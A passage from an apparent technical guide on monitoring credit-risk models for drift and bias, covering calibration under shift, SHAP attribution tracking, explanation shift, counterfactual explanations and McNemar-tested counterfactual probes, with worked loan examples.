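*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) measured that error on real loans. It trained models on 2013 loans from LendingClub, a US online lending platform, and tested them on loans from 2016, when the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models still ranked borrowers about as well as before, with an AUROC of around 0.65 for the best one. But their predicted probabilities differed from the actual default rates by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. A lender that added up these probabilities would have expected far fewer defaults than occurred.

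Shoeibi and colleagues removed most of the error by shifting every prediction by the same amount on the raw-score scale. But they calculated that amount from the 2016 outcomes, which a lender would not have when it needed the estimate. They could not establish why the default rate rose. Borrowers may have become riskier, but the data also leave out loans that were still running, which could have distorted the later figures.

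Calibration can break even if nobody's risk changes. Suppose 10% of people with a score of 8% are under 25. They default 12.5% of the time and the others 7.5%, so the group as a whole defaults at 8%. If the share of under-25s in this group then rises to 30%, the default rate becomes 9%, while the model still returns 8%. According to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), models calibrated on old data often become unreliable after such a change in the mix of inputs.

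*Importance weighting* can correct this kind of error without new outcomes. It gives old cases with known outcomes more or less weight so that, together, they resemble the new ones. In the example, each young borrower would count three times and each older borrower about 0.78 times, which gives the correct 9%. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents PAPE, a method that uses such weights to recalibrate the scores and then estimates performance from them. PAPE beat the alternatives in tests on more than 900 combinations of census data and models. *Confidence-based monitoring* (Kivimäki, 2025) acknowledges that it may fail if the new cases include kinds of people missing from the old data, or if the link between inputs and outcomes has changed. The lender has both problems, because it has no outcomes for the people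 it refused and cannot tell from its inputs whether the link has changed.

Correcting a performance estimate for the wrong cause of a change in inputs can make it less accurate than assuming that performance has not changed. Leest and colleagues studied a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a database fault replaces some users' activity with zero, which has no effect on whether they cancel. The researchers used importance weighting to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. The estimate was off by 0.01 when listening fell, but by 0.16 when the database was at fault. Assuming that performance had not changed gave an error of 0.09 for the database fault. The drop in activity looks similar either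 way, so engineers need records from the data pipeline to identify the cause.

### Why concept shift is invisible without outcomes

None of these methods can detect concept shift if the inputs stay the same. In the earlier example of rising interest rates, about 120 of every 1,000 borrowers with a score of 8% default instead of 80, but their applications and scores do not reflect the increase.

This holds for any monitoring method, however sophisticated. Everything the monitor receives consists of inputs x and scores f(x), where f is the fixed model, so its data depend only on the distribution of inputs, p(x). A pure concept shift changes p(y|x) and leaves p(x) alone. It follows that

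P(alarm | concept shift) = P(alarm | no shift)

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will therefore flag the shift only 5% of the time, even with a million more applications. Estimating accuracy from confidence also misses the shift, because the average score is still 8%. Tracking attributions or comparing the model with a second one trained on the same old loans can't detect it either, because both methods start from the same inputs.

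A concept shift often comes with other changes. Higher interest rates may also bring in more applicants with large debts, which would be visible in the inputs. Such a change is a reason to investigate, but it does not show how much the risk has risen for applicants whose details look the same as before.

The shift is easy to see once outcomes arrive. With 80 defaults expected and a standard deviation of about nine, 120 would be more than four standard deviations too high. But by then a year has passed, and the lender has approved another 72,000 loans. Counting missed payments in the first few months could give an earlier warning, although some of those borrowers will catch up. If the risk falls instead, and people with a score of 12% now default only 8% of the time, waiting doesn't help, because the lender refuses them all and never learns how many would have repaid.

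## Attributing scores to inputs and tracking the attributions over time

When an alarm goes off because scores have risen, the lender needs to find out which inputs raised them. An *attribution* is a number that measures how much one input moved a given score. If the lender stores attributions for every application, it can also notice when different inputs start to drive the scores, even if the scores look normal.

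### How SHAP divides up a score

*SHAP values* are a common kind of attribution. To calculate them, software starts from the average score, reveals an applicant's inputs one at a time, and credits each input with the change in the score when it appears. The change can depend on which inputs came earlier, so the software averages over every possible order. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, give the SHAP value of input i as

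φ_i = (1 / M!) × Σ_R [f(P ∪ {i}) − f(P)]

where M is the number of inputs and the sum runs over all M! orders R. P is the set of inputs that come before i in that order, and f(P) is the expected score when only the inputs in P are known.

Suppose a toy credit model scores default risk from two inputs, income and debt, and an applicant has a low income and little debt. The score is 0.50 with neither input known, 0.60 with only income known, 0.40 with only debt known, and 0.30 with both known. The final score may be so low because people with low incomes and little debt repaid especially reliably.

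| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| Debt, then income | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0 | −0.20 |

The two SHAP values add up to −0.20, the difference between the starting score of 0.50 and the final 0.30. Income gets zero because revealing it moves the score by 0.10 in either order, but in opposite directions. A model can therefore use an input that gets a zero attribution, although an input that never changes the expected score, whatever else is known, always gets zero. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses postcode should look at many applicants, because the effects of postcode could cancel out for any one of them.

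*SHAP interaction values*, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced, separate an input's own effect from its joint effects with other inputs. In the toy case, the joint effect of income and debt is 0.30 − 0.60 − 0.40 + 0.50 = −0.20, and each input gets half of it. That leaves −0.10 as debt's own effect and +0.10 as income's. Income's own effect and its −0.10 share of the joint effect cancel out.

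Lundberg and colleagues show that, for a fixed f, SHAP values are the only attributions that add up to the score, give an unused input zero, and never lower an input's value when the model changes to depend on it more. These properties do not make them the best explanation for every purpose. Other methods can rank the same applicant's inputs differently, and a later theorem shows that attributions can be no better than guessing at predicting how a score responds to a change.

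Calculating the values exactly is hard for most models, because 20 inputs can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways. For trees, Lundberg and colleagues found a shortcut that follows all combinations of known and unknown inputs down each tree at once. It gives exact values quickly but requires access to the trees, which the example lender doesn't have. The lender must either ask the vendor to run the calculation or estimate the values by sending the model many altered applications. These estimates are slow and vary from run to run. For a kidney-disease dataset with 333 inputs, Lundberg and colleagues calculated that precise estimates of the values would take almost two days of processor time, and that precise estimates of the interaction values would take more than three years.

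### Choosing the background data

The formula needs a score for an applicant whose income is unknown. To get one, software usually fills in other people's incomes, scores each completed application, and averages the results. These people's records are called the *background data*, and choosing different records can change the attributions.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, applied to a case where both equal 1. If the background is a single case with both inputs at 0, each input gets an attribution of 0.5. If the background case instead has the first input at 1 and the second at 0, the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1, even though the model and its output are the same. For the lender, comparing a refused applicant with all applicants shows what made this person riskier than average, while comparing them with approved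 applicants shows what set them apart from the people who got loans.

Tabular data rarely has a neutral baseline, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), and choosing between zeros, averages and medians can change the result substantially. More computing power doesn't solve this. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that two backgrounds define two different sets of true SHAP values, so even perfect estimates would disagree.

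According to *RelShap* (2026), the choice of background is important only when the background differs substantially from the training data. A lender that monitors for drift has to expect such differences. In a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value of an input is a × (x − μ), where a is the input's weight, x is the applicant's value and μ is the background average. Suppose the weight on the debt ratio is 2 and an applicant's ratio is 0.42. With a background average of 0.30, the attribution is +0.24. If the lender switches to a background of newer applicants with an average of 0.40, the attribution falls to +0.04, though neither the applicant nor the model has changed.

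Updating the background every month would be even worse. If the lender used each month's own applicants, the average attribution in a linear model would always be zero, so it would never reveal a general rise in debt. The lender should therefore keep the same background for as long as it keeps the model, and recalculate the reference attributions whenever it changes the background or the model.

Retraining can also change the explanation of a case that has little to do with the new data. *VARSHAP* (2025) describes models trained on two artificial datasets that differed only in how the inputs related to the outcome in one group. The SHAP values for a case far from that group still differed considerably between the two models, because SHAP compares each case with the whole population. A monitoring team could mistake this for a change in how the new model treats such cases.

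A lender must also choose how the software handles correlated inputs, such as income and debt. If the software fills in debts without regard to income, it may create unrealistic applicants, such as someone with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage, and the model's scores for them may mean little. If it fills in only values that fit the known inputs, an input that the model never uses can receive credit. For example, knowing that an applicant lives in a low-income postcode lowers their expected income, which changes the expected score. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither approach is right in general. A lender checking which inputs its model responds to should fill in values without regard to the known inputs, because an unused postcode then receives zero credit.

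The usual software for trees can also work without a separate background set. Where a tree splits on an unknown input, the software follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. This suits the example lender because the vendor could supply attributions without handing over its training data, and the comparison stays the same until the vendor retrains the model.

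### A monthly check

The lender can store the attributions in its log next to the raw score. For trees, it makes sense to explain the raw score instead of the probability, because the trees' outputs simply add up. The applicant whom the lender refused with a raw score of −1.90, a 13% risk, might have these entries:

| | Raw score |
|---|---|
| Average score | −2.40 |
| Debt ratio | +0.60 |
| Income | −0.20 |
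| Credit bureau score | +0.05 |
| Time in current job | +0.05 |
| Total | −1.90 |

The monitoring procedure then has four steps:

1. Fix the model version, the SHAP method and the background, and record all three.
2. For each application, check that the average score plus the attributions equals the logged raw score.
3. Each month, summarise the attributions for each input, for all applicants and for important groups such as refused applicants and those near the 10% line.
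4. Compare the summaries with those from a reference period.

Step 2 can catch a version mix-up. In the earlier example, version 7.3 scored an application at −2.31 while the lender's settings still listed version 7.2. If the explanation software had used version 7.2, the numbers would have added up to −2.05, and the mismatch would have revealed the problem the same day.

For step 3, analysts often average the absolute values of an input's attributions, which measures how strongly the input moves scores in either direction. But if income goes from lowering everyone's raw score by 0.2 to raising it by 0.2, this average stays the same. The lender should also keep the ordinary average, and ideally the full distribution. It can then apply the drift tests it already uses on inputs, such as PSI or the KS test, to the attributions.

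Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, ran a check of this kind on artificial card payments. Wu trained a fraud model on three months of data and explained its scores for the next 21 months. For each month, Wu turned the average absolute attributions into shares that add up to one, then measured their change from the previous month using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical. The average distance was 0.012 for all payments, but 0.057 for fraudulent ones and 0.043 for the 1% with the highest scores, so a team that looked only at the summary for all payments would have missed most of the movement.

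Part of this difference is probably noise. Wu used up to 2,000 payments a month for the overall figure, but had only 258 to 592 frauds. When Wu reduced the 2,000 to 1,000, the overall distance rose from 0.012 to 0.017, about the increase expected from sampling noise. The same scaling would give about 0.027 for a sample of 400, nearly half the figure for fraud. The fraud summary is also available only after banks confirm which payments were fraudulent. The summary for the top 1% is available immediately, but retraining the model changes which payments fall into that group.

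If the average score has changed, the lender can also ask which changes among the applicants were responsible. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026), from the bank J.P. Morgan, applies the SHAP formula to changes in the population instead of one person's inputs. The method takes a decision tree and records the share of people who go each way at every question, before and after the change. It then switches these shares from old to new in every possible order, and credits each one with its average effect on the mean score. In one test, a house-price model's average prediction was $60,400 higher in high-income areas of California than in low-income ones. Two differences accounted for over half of the gap: in the high-income areas, more houses had over six rooms, and fewer of those large houses had more than one bedroom.

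For a model with many trees, Bewley and colleagues analyse each tree separately and choose the one that leaves the least of the change unexplained. In a cancer model with 100 trees, the best left 0.4% unexplained and the worst 31.2%. They can also fit a new tree to a model whose workings they cannot see. Like all the methods so far, this one explains the scores, but a change in scores may be correct if the applicants have become riskier.

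### Attributing the error instead of the score

Once outcomes arrive, the lender can apply the same formula to the model's error. A negative attribution then means that an input made the prediction more accurate, and a positive one means that it made it worse. For the toy applicant, treat each of the four scores as a prediction and measure its squared error, with 0 for repayment and 1 for default:

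| | Applicant repays | Applicant defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Error with neither input known | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attribution to income | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Attribution to debt | −0.18 | +0.22 |
| Error with both known | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Debt lowers the score by 0.20 whether the applicant repays or defaults. This makes the score more accurate if the applicant repays and less accurate if they default. Attributing the score can't distinguish between these cases. Attributing the error can, but it requires knowing the outcome.

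Lundberg and colleagues introduced error attribution as a monitoring tool, using records of 147,000 procedures from two hospitals to predict how long each procedure would keep a patient in the operating room. They trained a model on the first year of data and simulated its use over the next three. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13, a typical mistake when engineers change a data pipeline. The fault was not visible in the overall error, because the two rooms accounted for only a small share of procedures, but the plot for room 6 showed it clearly. Knowing that a procedure took place in room 6 reduced the model's error before the swap and increased it afterwards. Drift tests on the inputs could also have missed the fault, since swapping two rooms that staff use equally often leaves the share of procedures in each room unchanged.

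The plots also revealed two problems that nobody had planted. First, a broken link in one hospital's records system had temporarily left the anaesthesia field blank for some procedures. Second, new equipment and staffing had gradually made a heart procedure, atrial fibrillation ablation, faster, so an input that had once improved the predictions ended up making them worse. This second problem resembles concept shift, and error attribution could find it because the true durations were known.

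The demonstration is a limited guide to everyday monitoring. The model had 2,185 inputs, and the researchers knew in advance which plot would show the swapped rooms. A team that tested every input at the 5% level would get about 109 false alarms per check. The hospital also learns how long a procedure took on the same day, but the example lender waits a year to learn of defaults. The lender could still use error attribution to find which input was responsible for last year's errors, or apply it sooner to early missed payments.

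### Explanation shift

A lender that has no outcomes can compare sets of old and new attributions. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, calls a difference between them *explanation shift*. To detect it, the analyst again trains a classifier to tell old from new, but on attributions instead of inputs. The old attributions come from cases that the monitored model was not trained on.

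A person's attributions add up to their score minus a fixed starting value, so any change in the score must also change the attributions. But attributions can change while the distribution of scores stays the same. *Explanation Shift* (2023), an earlier paper on the same method, illustrates this with a model that adds two inputs. In the old data, the first input lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The sums follow the same distribution, so a test on the scores detects no change, even though each input now contributes a different amount.

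Attributions can also reveal changes that tests on single inputs miss. Mougan Navarro trained a gradient-boosted model to predict the product of two unrelated inputs, then made the inputs slightly correlated without altering the distribution of either. With 50,000 cases in each set, KS tests on the inputs found no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while the same tests on the two attributions gave p-values below 10^−147. Monitoring attributions can also prevent some false alarms. In another experiment, Mougan Navarro shifted an input that had no bearing on the outcome. A test on that input raised an alarm, but tests on the scores and attributions did not.

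Monitoring the attributions had a smaller advantage over monitoring the scores. In a further test, Mougan Navarro increased the correlation between two inputs step by step and measured how closely each monitor's reading followed it, with 1 being a perfect match. The attribution classifier reached 0.99, a measure of the distance between old and new scores reached 0.97, and a classifier on the inputs reached 0.18. However, the attribution classifier was a logistic regression, which is a linear model, and a tree-based classifier might have done much better on the inputs. When the change was a new ethnic group appearing in US census data, a KS test on the inputs did as well as the attributions, at 0.99 against 0.98.

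A clearer benefit is that the detector helps locate the change. Mougan Navarro trained an income model on Californians from 2014 and applied it to every US state in 2018. California had changed least and Puerto Rico differed most. For Puerto Rico, the attributions for place of birth had changed most. The result also depends on the model, as it should. Decision trees with only one or two levels of questions were largely unaffected by a new group in the data, while more complex models responded to it.

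Mougan Navarro states that the method is "not able to predict the degradation of prediction performance". If a group with new attributions appears, the model may score it accurately or inaccurately. The lender also cannot detect concept shift without outcomes. Once outcomes are available, the lender could train a second model on the new data and compare its attributions with the old model's. In an artificial example, Mougan Navarro found a changed relationship this way even though inputs, outcomes and predictions all had the same distributions as before.

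### Stable attributions in a failing model

An attribution measures how much the model responds to an input, not whether it should. Suppose a fault in the lender's database gives each applicant somebody else's debt. The distribution of debts stays the same. If the model adds up a separate contribution from each input, the distribution of debt's attributions doesn't change either, so their average and their rank among the inputs stay the same. But the scores are now much less accurate. The fault might still show up in the combinations of attributions, for example if debt and income used to rise together and no longer do.

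Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, measured how often something like this happens. They trained two kinds of tree model, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, on five datasets, mostly about crime, credit and household spending. They then altered the test data and compared the inputs with the largest average SHAP values before and after. The following results show the range:

| Data and change | Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | Top three inputs that stayed in the top three | Top three ranks unchanged |
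|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, random noise | Random forest | 0.947 | 0.846 | 3 | 3 |
| Household spending, rescaled inputs | Gradient-boosted | 0.854 | 0.795 | 3 | 3 |
| Household spending, 2020 data | Random forest | 0.859 | 0.845 | 3 | 3 |
| Household spending, 2020 data | Gradient-boosted | 0.856 | 0.829 | 3 | 1 |
| Crime rates, rescaled inputs | Random forest | 0.902 | 0.811 | 1 | 0 |

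In the first row, the model lost a tenth of a point of AUROC while its five most important inputs kept their order. In the last row, a similar loss came with a large change in the attributions. Attributions therefore sometimes change when performance falls, but stable attributions are poor evidence that a model still works.

The same study looked at errors by group in the COMPAS data on rearrests. Zafar and colleagues perturbed the age and race inputs and measured the *false positive rate*, the share of people not rearrested whom the model had flagged.

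| Strength of the change | Group | False positives before | False positives after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Protected | 37.8% | 70.4% | 63.9% | 59.8% |
| High | Privileged | 10.2% | 36.2% | 68.0% | 63.6% |
| Low | Protected | 37.8% | 44.5% | 63.9% | 63.1% |
| Low | Privileged | 10.2% | 13.2% | 68.0% | 67.7% |

After the strong change, accuracy fell by only about four points in each group, but false positives rose by 33 points in the protected group and 26 in the privileged one. The gap between the groups grew from 28 to 34 points. Age was not among the five inputs with the largest SHAP values before or after the change, so someone watching only those five would have had no reason to look into it. Calculating false positives requires outcomes, so this comparison could not have given an early warning either.

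These results come mostly from tests with strong, artificial noise. In one kind of test, the researchers multiplied each input by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifted it far enough to substantially reduce the model's performance. Only the comparison of 2020 household spending with earlier years used a natural change, the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the losses there were small. The study also judged attributions mainly by the ranking of the top inputs. A ranking can stay the same while the underlying values change, and Mougan Navarro's classifier might have detected such changes.

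Zafar and colleagues propose combining attributions with other monitors and raising an alarm if any of them detects a change. Their system raised an alarm in all 22 reported tests, including one on a credit model whose AUROC had not changed. No test used unaltered data, so the results can't show how often the system would raise false alarms when the data has not changed.

### Whether attributions move before a model fails

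Attributions can give an early warning only if they change before performance drops. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) tested whether they do, using models that classify graphs, which are networks of points and links such as payments between accounts. For each graph, the model gave a set of possible answers, and these sets should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. A drop in this rate counted as failure, and the *lead* was the time between the attribution alarm and the failure.

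Szandala and Raczkowski expected attributions to change before predictions fail when a model can recognise a case from either of two patterns. If the first pattern gradually disappears from the data, the attributions move to the second straight away, but the model keeps predicting correctly until the second pattern goes too. Their experiments largely supported this. Across four kinds of gradual change, with 30 runs of each, the alarm based on attributions came before the failure by a median of 8 to 14.5 steps out of 130. It gave no early warning when both patterns vanished at once. For models that had never learned to rely on the second pattern alone, the alarm typically came after the failure.

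The main monitor, which tracked whether important links had lost their influence, also missed the failures that occurred when the number of background links increased. The models failed in all 30 of those runs, and the monitor raised no alarm in any of them. A second monitor, which tracked how influence was spread across types of link, raised an alarm in 29. But Szandala and Raczkowski added it to the alarm system only after the main monitor had reacted too late to one of the four gradual changes, so the second monitor's result needs a fresh test.

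On real Bitcoin transactions, the main monitor detected an artificial gradual change in all 15 runs, with a median lead of 27 steps and no false alarms on unchanged data. It gave no warning in any of 15 runs before the one real failure in the data, which followed the sudden shutdown of a darknet market. Every gradual failure in the study was artificial, and all the data were graphs. It remains untested whether attributions would give the example lender any early warning on a table of incomes and debts.

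## Changing one input and rerunning the model

A lender can find out what an applicant would have scored through another broker by changing the broker's code in a copy of the application and rerunning the model. Such altered applications have two uses. A *counterfactual explanation* starts from a decision about one person, usually an unwelcome decision, and identifies the closest version of the application that would have received a different one. To test the model with a *counterfactual probe*, the lender changes one input in many applications and records which decisions change.

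### Searching for the nearest approval

Wachter and colleagues write the search for a counterfactual explanation as an optimisation problem:

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ is an altered version, f is the fixed model, and y′ is the score the applicant needs. The first term penalises missing that score. The second term, d, is the distance between the two applications, so it penalises large changes. The weight λ sets how much the first term counts. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to the target.

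The applicant whom the lender refused has a raw score of −1.90, a 13% risk. This person earns 36,000 a year, owes 15,000 and has been in their job for one year. The target is −2.20, just under the 10% line. Suppose cutting the debt to 12,000 reaches the target, with a distance of 0.50. With λ = 1, the penalty for leaving the application unchanged is (0.30)² = 0.09, which is less than 0.50, so the search would return the refused application. With λ = 1,000, that penalty is 90, so the search would return the application with the smaller debt. The lender can then tell the applicant that they would have got the loan with a debt of 12,000.

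Wachter and colleagues used neural networks, where software can follow the slope of the score towards the target. A tree model's score moves in jumps and has no useful slope, so the lender could instead run many altered versions of an application through the model and keep the approved version closest to the original. This requires only black-box access.

Attributions don't show what change to an input would have reversed the decision. This applicant's debt ratio had the largest attribution, but they can't tell from it how much less debt would have been enough to get the loan. A higher income might have got them the loan, even though their income already counted in their favour.

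### Why one refusal has several explanations

The distance has to combine money with years. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the input's *median absolute deviation* (MAD), which is the median distance of all applicants from the middle value, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

Suppose the MAD is 10,000 for income, 6,000 for debt and two years for time in the current job. Cutting the debt by 3,000 then has a distance of 3,000 / 6,000 = 0.50. The table compares this change with three others that would also bring the applicant just under the line, using four ways of measuring distance. The last column uses data from a rival lender whose applicants' incomes vary more, with a MAD of 15,000.

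| Change | Divided by MAD | Divided by MAD, then squared | Not scaled | Rival lender's MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt down by 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3,000 | 0.50 |
| Income up by 6,000 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 6,000 | 0.40 |
| Two more years in the job | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Debt down by 1,500 and income up by 3,000 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 4,500 | 0.45 |

Each measure selects a different change. Squaring the differences favours several small changes over one large one. Without scaling, two years count as 2 and the debt as 3,000, so waiting looks like almost no change by comparison.

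Wachter and colleagues had this problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With unscaled squared distances, one below-average student would have needed an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that ends at about 4. With the MAD formula, the same student would have needed an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3, with no change in grades.

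Limits on what may change also affect the answer. If the applicant's debt is a fixed mortgage, the lender can exclude changes to it, and the formula then selects the higher income. Most systems should also exclude a lower age. However, an explanation that covers only changeable inputs may hide the ones that matter most to the applicant. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that such an explanation could conceal a decision's dependence on race and lead people to believe that they controlled the outcome. Even if the search allows race to change, its absence from the answer does not prove that the model ignores race. In the law school example, the same model scored all the students, but only the explanations for Black students included a change of race.

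All four statements about the refused applicant are true. Cutting the debt is sufficient for approval but not necessary, because a higher income would also be enough. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats necessary and sufficient reasons as the two basic forms of counterfactual explanation, and finds that nearly all existing methods produce sufficient ones.

US credit law has long required lenders to give reasons for a refusal, usually no more than four, but these reasons need not be counterfactuals. Barocas and colleagues describe two methods from the official guidance. A lender can compare the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants, then report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that group's average. Both methods identify the applicant's largest weaknesses, while a counterfactual usually identifies the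 smallest change that would have led to approval. The two kinds of explanation could therefore give a person different advice even when both are accurate.

### Acting on the explanation

An applicant who follows the advice may still be refused. If they find a job that pays 6,000 more, their time in the current job falls to zero, which may cancel the benefit of the higher income. If they wait for a raise instead, their time in the job also grows, and a smaller raise may be enough. Barocas and colleagues use income and time in the job to show that a change to one input rarely corresponds to a single real-world action. They add that a model may give better scores to people with two to four years in a job than to those with five or more, so an applicant who goes beyond the suggested change could end up worse off.

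The model may also change while the applicant pays off the debt. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, which the lender would have to honour even after retraining the model.

The lender has some power because it chooses which true statement to give. Barocas and colleagues point out that the lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for a loan at the interest rate that earns the lender most, without mentioning what a cheaper loan would require. Offering several explanations reduces this power but reveals more of the model.

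### Testing one input on matched pairs

Explanations for single applicants are a poor way to look for a pattern, and Wachter and colleagues themselves recommend large-scale statistics for finding systematic bias. Suppose the lender suspects that the model gives higher risks to people from a district where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. It can run a probe in five steps:

1. Choose the input to change, here the postcode, and its new value.
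2. Draw 2,000 recent applications from other districts and make a copy of each that differs only in the postcode.
3. Run both members of every pair through the same version of the system.
4. Count the decisions that change, separately for each direction.
5. Test whether one direction is more common than chance would explain.

The results might look like this:

| | Approved with the new postcode | Refused with the new postcode |
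|---|---|---|
| Approved with the real postcode | 1,154 | 46 |
| Refused with the real postcode | 18 | 782 |

The new postcode changes 64 decisions, or 3.2%. It removes 46 approvals and adds 18, so the approval rate falls by 1.4 percentage points, from 60% to 58.6%.

The usual test for such pairs is *McNemar's test*. It ignores the 1,936 pairs in which the decision stays the same. If the postcode had no overall direction, each changed decision would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b changes from approval to refusal and c in the other direction, the statistic is

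χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (46 − 18)² / 64 = 12.25

A value this large would occur by chance about 0.05% of the time (p ≈ 0.0005). The 95% confidence interval for the net effect is about 0.6 to 2.2 points.

Pairing makes the test far more sensitive. If the lender had compared two separate groups of 2,000 people, with approval rates of 60% and 58.6%, the p-value would have been about 0.37, because differences between the people would have hidden the effect of the postcode.

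When few decisions change, the formula is a rough approximation, so it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities directly. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which examines software that ranks job applicants, switches to the exact calculation below 25 changed pairs. With nine changes one way and one the other, the exact p-value is about 0.02. The paper's method also measures the average change in score and rank, and the lender should do the same. An applicant whose risk rises from 4% to 8% still gets the loan, so counting changed decisions would not reveal the increase.

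### Reading the counts

The lender's model always returns the same score for the same application, so if changing only the postcode changes the decision, that proves the postcode made a difference for that person. McNemar's test is needed only to establish whether such changes tend to go in one direction across applicants. A language model's answers can vary with wording alone, so *Compared to What?* (2026) compares the effect of changing demographic details with the effect of an ordinary paraphrase.

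The total number of changed decisions is a poor measure of harm. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) changed protected attributes in two standard datasets. In the Adult census data, 8.0% of decisions changed, but only 0.90% of all decisions were harmful, meaning that the person would have advanced if not for those attributes. In the COMPAS data, 2.7% of decisions changed and 2.65% were harmful, so almost every change revealed a harm. The ranking of two systems can therefore reverse depending on whether an auditor counts all changes or only harmful ones.

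A net effect can be misleading too. If the new postcode had turned 32 younger applicants' approvals into rejections and 32 older applicants' rejections into approvals, McNemar's statistic would be zero. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness tests for medical AI, found that McNemar's test almost never detected simulated effects that alternated in direction from case to case. The lender should report both counts, overall and for important groups.

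Finding no changes is also limited evidence. If none of 2,000 decisions changed, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence. That would be 15 of the lender's 10,000 monthly applicants.

### When the altered cases mislead

Changing one number can create an applicant who could not exist. Suppose the lender raises the refused applicant's income from 36,000 to 45,000 but leaves the debt ratio at 0.42. Those figures imply a debt of 18,900, though the application lists 15,000. To avoid this, the lender can change the income in the data as received and let the data pipeline recalculate the ratio, which gives 0.33. Some combinations will still be unrealistic, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. The lender can leave out combinations that never occur in its log, but should report how many pairs this removes.

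This method can also miss discrimination through proxies. If the model has no input for ethnicity, switching ethnicity can't change any decision, even if postcode and type of employment reveal it. Adding such an input doesn't solve this. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) switched race in predictions of reoffending, kept everything else the same, and applied McNemar's test. It concluded that some models did not discriminate and might even favour the protected group. The test supports a narrower conclusion, because a model could still disadvantage people through their arrest records or addresses, which were not changed.

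*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) deals with proxies in credit decisions by matching each applicant with a real person from the other group who has similar financial details, letting postcode and other proxies differ as they do in life. This avoids invented applicants, but the two people may differ in ways that the data don't record, and the paper does not claim that its pairs isolate cause and effect. Someone must also decide which details count as financial. Matching on income, for example, leaves out any disadvantage that comes from unequal pay.

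Changing one input can miss effects that pass through other inputs. Suppose parental leave means that women have, on average, spent less time in their current job, and the model predicts higher risk for people with short job histories. Switching only the applicant's sex will miss this effect. Shortening the job history as well will reveal it, but the result depends on how many months the lender subtracts. Wachter and colleagues consider accurate causal models of how inputs affect each other extremely difficult to build, and they change inputs independently in their own explanations. The lender should at least state which inputs it held fixed, because that determines which kind of unfairness the probe could have found.

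Finally, the probe may test a different system from the one that makes the decisions. An automated probe bypasses the loan officer, so it can't reveal bias in overrides. A vendor could also give test applications special treatment. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) compares this to cheating on car emissions tests and proposes unannounced tests with unusual changes, mandatory logs of any difference in how the system processes tests, and penalties. The unaltered application in each pair is real and has a logged score, so the lender can check that the test system returns the same score, apart from rounding. This check would expose an outdated test server, but not a vendor that alters only its answers to the changed applications.

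### Standing probes

A single probe tests one version of the system on one group of applicants. The lender can monitor both over time by keeping two sets of pairs.

The first set stays fixed. The lender stores 2,000 pairs with all 4,000 raw scores and reruns them before every announced model change, and perhaps every night. An unchanged system must return the same scores, so any difference reveals an unannounced change. These reruns could have caught the vendor's early switch of some traffic to version 7.3, if some of the test queries had gone to that version. When a change is planned, the lender can compare the two versions' results. Suppose version 7.2 turns 46 approvals into refusals and 18 refusals into approvals, and the corresponding numbers for version 7.3 are 90 and 15. The net effect has then grown from 1.4 to 3.75 percentage points, and the new version must be the cause because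 the applications are identical.

The second set comes from recent traffic and is replaced each month, because the fixed set gradually stops resembling current applicants. If the lender starts advertising to students, a set from the previous year will contain few of them, and a postcode effect that is strongest among students will hardly show. If the fixed set gives the same results as before but the monthly set doesn't, the applicants have probably changed, though chance can also move the monthly figures. Fresh cases also make it harder for a vendor to tune its model to a test it has already seen.

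Each probe takes thousands of queries. Klaise and colleagues describe explanation software that sends altered cases either to the live model or to an exact copy. Using a copy keeps these cases separate from customers' requests, but the copy must receive every update that the live model does. As with drift tests, a lender that probes many inputs every month needs a stricter significance level or a second sample to confirm each finding.

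### The EU right to an explanation

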